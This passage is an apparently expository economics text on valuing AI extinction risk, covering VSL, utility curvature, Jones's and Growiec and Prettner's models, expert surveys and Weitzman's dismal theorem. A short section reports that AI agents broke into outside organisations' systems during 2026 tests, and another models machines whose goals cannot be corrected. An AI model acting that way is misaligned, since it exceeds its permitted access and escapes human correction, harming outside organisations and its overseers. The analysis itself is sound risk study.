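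Suppose that utility is 1 a year and the discount rate is 2 percent, which makes the whole future worth 50. A recession that cuts utility by a tenth for five years reduces that value by about 0.5. Extinction today reduces it by 50, about a hundred times as much, and extinction fifty years from now reduces it by about 18. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the whole future is worth 20, and extinction today is about 45 times as bad as the recession. The discount rate matters so much partly because the integral includes years after everyone now alive has died, and people disagree about how much weight those years deserve.

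The survival term also makes the absolute level of utility matter. In an ordinary policy comparison, an analyst can add the same amount to everyone's utility in every year without changing the ranking, because people are alive under all the options. With S_t in the formula, extinction destroys that added amount too, so the analyst has to decide how much better it is to be alive than dead. Economists use the VSL to estimate this. In the simple model in Lashkari's slides, the VSL is u/u′, the utility of being alive divided by the utility of one more dollar, so someone who would pay a lot for a little safety must value being alive highly. Any flaw in the VSL therefore carries over into the survival integral.

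### When the risk is large

Extrapolating from what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death can give impossible values for large risks. If someone would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the same rate implies that they would pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Few people have that much, and willingness to pay cannot exceed a person's wealth. The compensation people would demand for accepting a risk has no such limit, because the money would be of little use to them if they died.

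A hypothetical example shows where the two differ. A woman has $2.5 million, including her future earnings, and a VSL of $10 million. Her utility curvature is 2, as in Jones's model, and she doesn't care about leaving money to heirs.

| Risk of death | Risk × VSL | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 percent | $100,000 | $96,000 | $105,000 |
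| 10 percent | $1 million | $714,000 | $2 million |
| 20 percent | $2 million | $1.1 million | no sum is enough |
| 50 percent | $5 million | $1.7 million | no sum is enough |

For risks up to about 1 percent, the three measures nearly agree. At 10 percent, she would demand almost three times what she would pay. At 20 percent, no payment could compensate her, because with this curvature there is a limit to how much money can benefit her. If the public has a right not to face the risk, the last column applies, and a large enough risk would fail a cost-benefit test however large the benefits.

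Real people may differ a good deal from her. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a study of decision systems in medicine, reports what one expert said he would pay to avoid risks of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. His answers were consistent with a value of $20 million per life, to within a factor of two. This suggests that multiplying the probability of death by a fixed value per life can work for risks of up to 5 percent, but the evidence is one man's answers about hypothetical payments.

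The value of avoiding a large risk also depends on what people expect if they survive. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who expects AI to bring lasting prosperity unless it causes extinction. The planner would give up 70 percent or more of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. A planner with a discount rate of 5 percent would give up less than 35 percent if extinction were a hundred years away.

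Scholars also disagree about how to value very small risks. *The Black Hole Case* reports a conjecture by the judge Richard Posner that people might demand no compensation at all for tiny risks. The article rejects his adjustment, arguing that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. A 1998 experiment described in *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) suggests the opposite of Posner's conjecture. Subjects could have $220,000 for swallowing one of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly, and about half refused. At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent, so refusing the money implies a VSL above $220 trillion. People take greater risks than that to buy groceries, so it is doubtful that the refusals reflected a price for risk. The subjects may have been disgusted by the bargain or distrusted the odds.

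None of this has much effect on the four-option example, where the rules lower the chance of catastrophe by between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points. Even for a reduction of 1.4 points, the person in the table would pay only about 5 percent less than the VSL multiplied by the reduction in risk. But that multiplication is not reliable for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 or 75 percent and wants to value removing all of it.

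### When everyone dies together

Adding up individual lives assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, her comments on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) questioned this assumption and compared his figures with US spending on asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She estimates that US work on asteroid deflection lowered the chance of losing the country's population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of at most $3 billion. With 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model.

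One explanation is that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. Another, from Chevalier, is that the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge and so puts little pressure on politicians. Chevalier's explanation seems more likely, since 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority. Other countries also benefit from American spending without paying for it, which weakens America's incentive to spend. The $0.75 million is therefore better evidence of what governments do than of what their citizens want.

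The VSL cannot show whether people place extra value on humanity's survival. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a selfish person discounts the future at a rate equal to the individual risk of death plus the risk of extinction, and has no reason to treat the two differently. The wages and purchases used to estimate the VSL reflect only the individual risk, so they leave out whatever people care about beyond their own lives. In its *SAB Report*, the EPA Science Advisory Board accepts that people may pay a different amount to reduce everyone's risk than to reduce their own, but considers the research too limited to justify adjusting the figures.

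Human extinction is arguably worse than the sum of the individual deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that expected deaths are a poor measure of safety, because rational people are normally averse to risk. The certain loss of 8,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion have the same expected number of deaths, but a society averse to very large losses would consider the gamble worse. Extinction also ends things that ordinarily survive a person's death, such as families and unfinished work. Someone concerned with fairness might still prefer the gamble, since everyone would share the same fate.

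### What the valuations do to the ranking

At $10 million per life and annual output of $86,000 per person, the death of a country's whole population is equivalent to losing about 115 years of output, or 11,500 in the units of the four-option example. Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million per life gives about 870. An analyst who ignored the deaths and counted only five years of lost output would use 500. The example's costs and probabilities stay the same.

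| Loss from a catastrophe | Audits | Licence | Pause | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 1 | −5 | Audits |
| 870 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 0.2 | Licence |
| 1,000 (original example) | 3.5 | 6 | 2 | Licence |
| 11,500 | 45.5 | 111 | 149 | Pause |

The switch point of 2,000 between the licence and the pause corresponds to a VSL of about $1.7 million. Every figure in the American government's range is well above that, so using $7 million rather than $16.5 million would not change the choice. The choice depends more on how many people the catastrophe would kill. At $10 million per life, and counting only deaths, the pause ranks first if more than about 17 percent of the population would die, and audits rank first if fewer than about 5 percent would.

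If the loss is 11,500, the pause could cost half a year's output and still tie with the licence. At its original cost of 12, it would come first if it left the risk just over 0.07 points lower than the licence would. An analyst who accepts the standard VSL for extinction therefore needs to know whether a pause would be safer than a licence by more than that margin.

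## How much catastrophic risk faster growth can justify

A rule that slows AI down also delays AI's benefits. In the four-option example, the licence has a cost of 4 and the pause a cost of 12, and delayed products account for only part of each. Those figures would be far too low if AI were about to make everyone ten times richer, and the pause might then no longer rank first, even if a catastrophe would kill the whole population. The size of the underestimate depends on how much people gain from extra wealth once they are already fairly well off.

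### Curvature and acceptable risk

This is what utility curvature, η, measures. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if η is 1, a quarter if η is 2 and an eighth if η is 3. Economists usually choose a utility function in which η is the same at every level of consumption:

u(c) = a + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

When η is 1, the function becomes a + ln c, which economists call logarithmic utility. As before, being dead has a utility of zero, and the VSL fixes the constant a.

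In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 by spreading a VSL of $10 million over 40 remaining years. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's utility is 6 whatever the value of η.

Suppose that AI would either kill everyone at once or permanently multiply everyone's consumption by ten, and that without it life would go on as it is now. Using it then raises expected utility as long as the risk of extinction is below

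1 − u(before) / u(after)

With logarithmic utility, the tenfold increase raises utility from 6 to 8.3, and the largest acceptable risk is about 28 percent. With η at 2, utility rises only to 6.9 and the largest acceptable risk falls to 13 percent. With η at 3, the figures are about 6.5 and 8 percent.

| Consumption multiplied by | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
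| 100 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinity | any risk short of certainty | 14% | 8% |

The columns for η = 2 and η = 3 barely change after the second row because utility has a ceiling whenever η is above 1. At η = 2 the ceiling is 7, and the average American already has six sevenths of that, so no amount of wealth could justify a risk of extinction above one in seven. Logarithmic utility rises slowly but has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk of extinction.

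A single figure for acceptable risk also hides differences between people. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to accept risk. With η at 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a 26 percent risk for a tenfold increase, while someone with twice the average would accept only about 6 percent.

### Jones's two models

In Jones's simpler model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile if the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If the risk is 1 percent a year, society should stop when the value reaches 10.

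| η | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on, for any of these values of η. The first year of use would bring an expected loss of 2 percent of 6, or 12 percent of a year's consumption, and a gain of only 10 percent. With logarithmic utility, doubling a small yearly risk changes the best policy from forty years of use to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

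His richer model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. He also tries a version in which AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| η | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
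|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When η is 2, the risk worth accepting for infinite consumption is 7.1 percent, half the one-in-seven risk in the static case. It is lower because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the utility ceiling anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner.

Longer lives change the answer because they add years of utility, which do not lose value as people get richer. Jones discounts future utility at 1 percent a year on top of mortality. At a death rate of 1 percent, the expected future is worth 50 years of life, and at half that rate it is worth about 67. With η at 2, a planner would accept a risk of about 26 percent to halve the death rate, even if AI added nothing to growth. The case for taking a large risk is therefore much stronger if AI would cure diseases than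 if it would only make goods cheaper.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for a singularity at η = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without the medical gains, but rises from 30 to 91 percent with them. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and part of the gain goes to people who do not yet exist.

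### Growiec and Prettner's thresholds

Jones's planner faces a risk of extinction only at the start. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also consider later disasters. They assume that very fast growth requires handing the main decisions to machines, because human decision-making would hold the economy back. If people keep control, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If machines take over and share human goals, it grows by between 5 and 40 percent. But the machines may have other goals and cause extinction at once. Or their goals may suit people at first but be impossible to correct later, and cause extinction after some decades. The danger may also increase as the economy grows.

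The table gives the largest risk of immediate extinction that their planner would accept.

| η | Growth with AI | Discount rate 0.2% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5% | no comparison possible | 40% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 30% | no comparison possible | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 30% | 88% | 45% | 34% |
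| 1.5 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.08% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.0002% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

With logarithmic utility, a patient planner accepts more risk than an impatient one, because the utility gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening and patience gives distant years more weight. With η at 1.5 or 2, the most patient planner accepts the least risk, because utility approaches the same upper limit whether growth is fast or slow, and extinction would end either path.

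Growiec and Prettner also calculate how late a certain extinction would have to come for the planner to build the AI anyway. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, it would have to be at least 42 years away for logarithmic utility, 196 years for η of 1.5 and 379 years for η of 2. A less patient planner, with a discount rate of 5 percent and logarithmic utility, would accept certain extinction in 50 years in exchange for 10 percent growth until then.

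In other cases the planner never builds the AI. With η at 2, an immediate risk of 0.003 percent is enough to rule it out at every growth rate and discount rate tested. If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption and nobody acts to reduce it, the planner refuses to build the AI when η is 1.5 or 2, unless consumption has almost no effect on risk. If the risk rises only to a fixed limit, a planner with η of 1.5, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate builds the AI only if that limit is at most about 0.009 percent a year.

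These thresholds are hundreds or thousands of times lower than Jones's, and curvature explains only part of the gap. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence and leave out the constant a, so their function determines the value of life without using evidence on what people pay for safety. Their thresholds correspond to starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. At that level, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption if η is 1.5 and about 47,000 if η is 2, compared with 6 for Jones. With η at 2, an average American would pay roughly $75,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, compared with $10 under the standard VSL.

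If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption, with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the acceptable risk is about 16 percent for η of 1.5 and 8 percent for η of 2, rather than 0.28 percent and 0.0012 percent. So Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a planner with realistic curvature would tolerate almost no risk depends on a value of life that nobody's behaviour supports. The corrected figures are still not reassuring, because some AI researchers consider risks in this range likely.

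### When welfare is infinite

Some entries in Growiec and Prettner's table aren't numbers, because total welfare is infinite in those cases. When η is 0.7, utility eventually grows at about three tenths the rate of consumption. If consumption grows by 30 percent a year, utility eventually grows by about 9 percent a year. This is faster than the 3 percent discount rate, so each year adds more to total welfare than the year before.

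Any positive chance of an infinite gain has an infinite expected value. A planner who maximises expected welfare must therefore prefer AI with a 99 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of an infinite gain to a safe future of ordinary growth. Jones finds the same result for a singularity whenever η is 1 or less, and calls it unappealing.

The criterion also stops ranking the options that remain. Suppose that AI without regulation would have a 50 percent risk of extinction, and a licence would lower this to 1 percent without slowing growth. The licence is plainly better, but both options have infinite expected welfare, so their difference has no value. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, even the future without AI is infinite, and the planner has no basis for choosing between building AI and not building it. (Infinite losses cause similar trouble when probabilities are unknown.)

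One response is that no economy can grow by 30 percent a year forever. Within about 700 years, consumption would have grown by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the analyst stops adding up welfare at that point, the total is finite and the licence ranks above no regulation again. But the advice is no more sensible, because with η at 0.7 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would still accept a risk of extinction above 99.99 percent. A value of η above 1 avoids both problems, but that isn't evidence that η is above 1.

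### What the evidence on curvature covers

Growiec and Prettner call 1.5 an empirically reasonable value, citing studies by Raj Chetty and Fatih Guvenen. But economists infer curvature from choices such as how much people save and what financial risks they take, and different choices can imply quite different values, even within the range of ordinary incomes. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, describes a well-known puzzle in finance. People who choose safe bonds over much more profitable shares behave as if η were high, while people who save for a future in which they expect to be richer behave as if it were low.

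The choices also involve levels of consumption far below those in the models. Jones notes that American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 30 percent growth, consumption would pass a thousand times its present level in 23 years. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3 percent, about 85 percent of the gain from AI in Growiec and Prettner's model comes after that point. The high risks their planner accepts in this case therefore depend mostly on how people would value consumption that no one has ever had. The experience of today's billionaires is weak evidence of that value, because they partly enjoy being richer than everyone else, and AI could not give everyone that advantage.

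A high η estimated today may also be misleading, because it describes the goods people can buy today. Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a ceiling as people get more horses, and they would be right about horses. But a middle-class American seems better off than anyone could be with any number of horses and nothing else. In Trammell's model, people spread their spending over a range of products and total utility is

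U = L × u(C / L)

where C is consumption and L is the size of the range. More of the same products brings people closer to a ceiling, while new kinds of products raise it.

New products make a large difference to the static case. With η at 2 and a tenfold increase in consumption, the acceptable risk is 13 percent if AI brings no new products, about 21 percent if the range of products grows by a tenth, and 56 percent if the range doubles. *Growth models and new goods*, a 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces an abstract in which Trammell says that standard models usually understate the welfare gains from growth for this reason.

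The model may also explain why savers seem to have a lower η than investors. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people need a return of 2 percent, after allowing for impatience, to persuade them to save. An economist who ignores new products would conclude that η is 1. But if the range of products grows by 1 percent a year, spending per product grows by only 1 percent, and the true η is 2.

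Trammell presents these as preliminary thoughts and does not claim that new products are the main cause of the puzzle. Savers may expect to develop expensive habits, or to need more money to keep up with richer neighbours. Either would make them save more without making anyone better off in the way a new medicine does. The horse example makes it plausible that the ceiling can rise, but nobody knows how far AI would raise it.

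It is also unclear whose risk aversion should set the curvature of the utility function. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to a risk everyone shares than to an equal risk each person faces separately. They also note that the heads of AI companies, who may make the decision in practice, are probably less averse to risk than most people.

### If standing still is also dangerous

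In both Jones's models and Growiec and Prettner's comparisons, a society that declines AI is safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that dangerous technologies may already exist. If so, faster development could lower total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and making society rich enough to want to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In an earlier version (2024), they write that acceleration usually raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration is itself a source of danger.

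Many people worried about AI believe that one of those exceptions applies, so this argument does not rule out every pause. But it does mean that an analyst should subtract the risk of declining AI from the risk of developing it. In the static case with η at 2, if declining AI leaves a 5 percent risk of extinction that successful AI would remove, the acceptable risk from AI rises from 13 to 17 percent. This correction is modest unless the existing risk is large.

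### The cost of delay in the four-option example

Suppose that AI would multiply consumption by ten as soon as companies released it. A licence would delay this by three months, a pause would delay it by a year, and audits would not delay it. A catastrophe would kill everyone, at a loss of 11,500, and people consume about half of national output. The other costs and the probabilities stay the same.

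If every unit of consumption counts equally, a year's delay costs nine years of current consumption, or 450. But most of the consumption lost would be worth much less to people than what they consume now. Adjusting for this reduces the cost to 115 with logarithmic utility, 45 with η at 2 and 25 with η at 3.

| How the analyst values extra consumption | Audits | Licence | Pause | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
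| Face value | 45.5 | −1.5 | −301 | Audits |
| η = 1 | 45.5 | 82 | 34 | Licence |
| η = 2 | 45.5 | 100 | 104 | Pause |
| η = 3 | 45.5 | 105 | 124 | Pause |

The pause is the best option when η is 2 or more, although an analyst who simply added up the lost output would reject it by a huge margin. At η = 2 its lead over the licence is small, and medical progress could reverse it. If AI would also halve a death rate of 1 percent, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.5 percent of the population, a loss worth another 57.5 at the same value per life. The licence would then rank first with η at 2 or 3. Most people who die in a given year are old and lose fewer years of life than average, but at η = 2 the licence would still rank first if each of those deaths counted for only a fifth as much.

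The figures in the table also depend on the tenfold increase happening. If AI had only a one-in-ten chance of producing it, and no effect on mortality, the expected loss from delay would be a tenth as large and the pause would rank first in every row.

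## Ranking options when the probabilities are unknown

The rankings so far all assumed a chance of catastrophe, such as 2 percent under no new rule, but nobody knows the real figure. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, and economists call such a danger a risk. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence is too weak to estimate the probabilities even roughly. Advanced AI has no record of catastrophes to count, and future systems may behave differently from those people have studied.

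Economists disagree about whether to calculate expected values when probabilities are unknown. Millner (2013) explains in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that some consider the method appropriate only when probabilities are known. Strict Bayesians answer that a rational person must always assign some probability, even without any information. In his Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh accepted that unknown probabilities make expected values harder to apply. But he thought that giving up cost-benefit analysis would mean giving up a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. That is a good reason to keep doing the calculation, but the result is useful only if it holds for more than one guess at the probabilities.

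### Ten times lower and ten times higher

In the four-option example, it does not. The table multiplies every probability by 0.1 and by 10 but leaves the costs and the loss of 1,000 unchanged.

| Option | Gain, probabilities × 0.1 | Gain, original | Gain, probabilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audits | −0.1 | 3.5 | 39.5 |
| Licence | −3 | 6 | 96 |
| Pause | −10.6 | 2 | 128 |
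| Ranked first | No new rule | Licence | Pause |

The chance of catastrophe under no new rule is 0.2 percent in the low case and 20 percent in the high case. An analyst who can't choose between them might hope that averaging would lead back to the licence. It doesn't, because the high case contributes far more to the average. With equal odds on the two cases, the pause has an expected gain of 58.7 and the licence 46.5. The licence ranks first only if the analyst gives the high case a weight between about 5 and 19 percent. Under deep uncertainty, there is no evidence to justify one weight over another. (Maximin and minimax regret, two rules that choose without probabilities, have problems of their own.)

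### What surveys of experts can support

Probability estimates usually come from surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and worded the question differently for different groups.

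| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

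The wording that mentions loss of control produced the highest median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that they did not have a settled estimate in mind. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

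Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part. This is normal for a large expert survey, but how much researchers worry about AI may have affected whether they answered. The respondents were also experts in building AI, with no known skill at forecasting.

The median estimates have been stable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that a 2016 survey of researchers produced a median of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" outcome. The medians for extinction did not change between 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may think the danger does not depend on the date, or they may be using 5 percent as a convenient way of saying "unlikely, but not to be ignored".

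Other groups give quite different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 percent before the event. Much of the difference is probably because these people had chosen to attend, though the question was also worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the meantime. Among well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites both figures and found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety research. This is a reason to doubt some of the low estimates, but it does not show that the high ones are accurate.

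These surveys suggest that many informed people think the danger is large enough to matter, so an analyst should not set the probability to zero and should test the ranking at 0.2, 5 and 15 percent. If every respondent's answer deserves equal weight, the analyst should use the mean answer to calculate the expected loss, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

But ranking the rules requires knowing how much each would lower the probability, and none of these questions covered that. Suppose the chance of catastrophe really is 5 percent. A licence that cut that chance by a twentieth would prevent an expected loss of 2.5 at a cost of 4, so the government should not adopt it. A licence that halved the chance would prevent an expected loss of 25.

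### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

During tests by their developers in 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents showed that safeguards can fail and that AI systems can take serious actions nobody asked them to take.

Past incidents provide limited evidence about how often to expect a catastrophe. To estimate that frequency, an analyst would need to know how many similar runs ended without trouble and what share of incidents could grow into a disaster. Nobody can estimate that share from experience, because no incident has grown into one. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26 percent a year, ten years would pass without one about one time in twenty.

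### The dismal theorem

Small disasters are generally a poor guide to the chance of enormous ones. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that not knowing that chance can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. His list of possible disasters other than climate change included "runaway computer systems".

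Consumption today is 1, and consumption in the future is c. Weitzman works with its logarithm, y, which is 0 if nothing changes and falls toward minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. He asks how much present consumption people would give up for one more certain unit in the future. Leaving out impatience, the answer is

E[M] = E[e^(−ηy)]

where η is utility curvature. The worse the possible futures, the more an extra unit is worth.

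Suppose first that y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation s. Then

E[M] = e^(η²s²/2)

With η at 2, an extra unit is worth 7.4 if s is 1, about 3,000 if s is 2 and about 66 million if s is 3. Each value is finite because the normal distribution has thin tails, meaning extreme outcomes become unlikely so quickly that they hardly affect the average.

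Nobody knows the standard deviation, s, so analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, which describes what seemed likely before the data arrived. Weitzman uses a prior in which the probability of s is proportional to s^(−k), so very large values are unlikely but never impossible. After updating on the data, the analyst averages over all the possible bell curves. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, where probabilities fall only as a power of the distance from the centre.

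The average value of an extra unit of consumption weights its value in each outcome by that outcome's probability. Suppose that n + k is 10 and η is 2, and compare a disaster at y = −10 with one at y = −20. The deeper disaster is about a thousand times less likely, but an extra unit of consumption is worth 485 million times as much in it. Each further doubling of y increases this imbalance, so the average is infinite. If η is above 1, expected utility is minus infinity as well.

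More data moves the problem to lower values of y but does not solve it. Even when n + k is 1,000, the value of consumption grows faster than the probability falls once y is below about −500.

If the theorem applied to AI, any rule that removed part of the tail would have an infinite benefit, and society should give up almost everything for it. As with infinite gains, the government could not rank the rules that left some of the tail in place.

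The infinity, however, comes from outcomes in which consumption falls impossibly low. At y = −10, people would consume less than a twenty-thousandth of what they do today, and they would starve long before consumption fell that far. Weitzman knew this, and most of the debate has been about what should replace that part of the calculation.

### Which assumption to give up

One reply is that the tail has to be very fat. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows this with a simpler model, in which the probability of very low consumption is proportional to c^m. Expected utility is finite as long as

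η < m + 2

The expected loss is finite despite the fat tail if η is 2.5 and m is 1.5, but infinite if η is 3.5 and m is 1. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough to trigger the theorem. This evidence supports dropping the assumption of an extremely fat tail for ordinary economic disasters, but past wars and depressions provide little evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

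Millner questions the prior that produces the fat tail. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives a prior that falls exponentially, and he concludes that the resulting distribution has a thin tail. That tail does fall faster than any power, but in the bell-curve case E[M] is still infinite, because e^(η²s²/2) grows faster than an exponential prior shrinks. To make E[M] finite, the prior would have to give very large values of s much less probability, and ignorance is a poor reason for doing that.

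Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice among policies, just as a danger that none of the four rules can reduce does not affect their ranking. Other economists have shown that even if the first unit of consumption sent to the future has infinite value, society need not send everything. It should stop when one more unit is worth no more in the future than today.

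That argument assumes that society can send consumption to the future with certainty. Millner doubts this, because even a strict climate policy leaves some chance of disaster. In his version, policy changes only the probabilities, and the expected loss can stay infinite whatever society does. If the probability of extreme warming falls with the square of the temperature under every policy, and consumption also falls with the square, the expected loss is infinite once η is above 1.5. A steeper damage estimate from Weitzman lowers that threshold to about 1.15. Physics may limit how warm the planet can get by a given date, but Millner points out that consumption could still fall to zero within that limit. The usual models, by contrast, have people consuming something even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

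The more convincing replies change the utility function. Nordhaus observes that someone with Weitzman's function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, and that no society behaves this way. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) drops the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption can rise without limit. Pindyck sees no reason to treat the loss of nearly all consumption as infinitely bad, terrible as it would be. With any cap on that value, the expected value is finite however fat the tail.

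Millner agrees that this kind of reply works, but it leaves open how bad a catastrophe is for society, and individual preferences may not settle that. He shows that adding up people's preferences can produce an unlimited social loss even if every person's utility is bounded, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" of his approach than to its particulars, so he might have accepted a version without the infinite result.

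### The bound decides the answer

A finite loss can still be almost any size. In Pindyck's model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level. He compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution, both with about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5 degrees. The table uses his formulas, with η = 2, to show the expected value of one more unit of consumption, relative to a value of 1 today.

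| Value stops rising when consumption has fallen by | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 99% | 63 | 13 |
| 99.9% | 298 | 13 |
| Never | infinite | 13 |

With a low cap, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for action. Pindyck therefore concludes that the debate over fat and thin tails matters less than economists had thought. But if the tail is fat, moving the cap from a 90 percent loss to a 99.9 percent loss makes the answer 25 times as large. No one has observed how people value consumption in a society that has lost 99 percent of it.

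Weitzman's own bound has the same weakness, as he admitted. He sets a lowest survivable level of consumption and works it out from a number λ (lambda), which plays the part of the VSL for a whole civilisation. With η at 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid a catastrophe with probability q is

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

If the probability is 0.5 percent, people would give up 4.8 percent of consumption when λ is 10, 33 percent when it is 100 and 83 percent when it is 1,000. Weitzman takes 100 as a rough figure for an ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL) divided by consumption, and presumes that the value for civilisation is much higher. Because an ordinary VSL is about a hundred times a year's consumption, these percentages are best read as shares of one year's consumption, so 83 percent is less drastic than it sounds.

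Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 is like raising the loss in the four-option example from 1,000 to 10,000, which moves the pause from third place to first. Weitzman warned that removing the infinity would leave a large number that depends on assumptions nobody really understands. His warning seems right, and it matters more for AI than the theorem does.

Weitzman also suggested judging when to worry about a disaster by how well its probability is known. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so the chance of a large impact is small and almost known. Climate change seemed to him much more uncertain, because there was little data and no firm reason to rule out the worst cases. By that test advanced AI belongs with climate change, although Weitzman thought the other disasters on his list were less critical than climate change.

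### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

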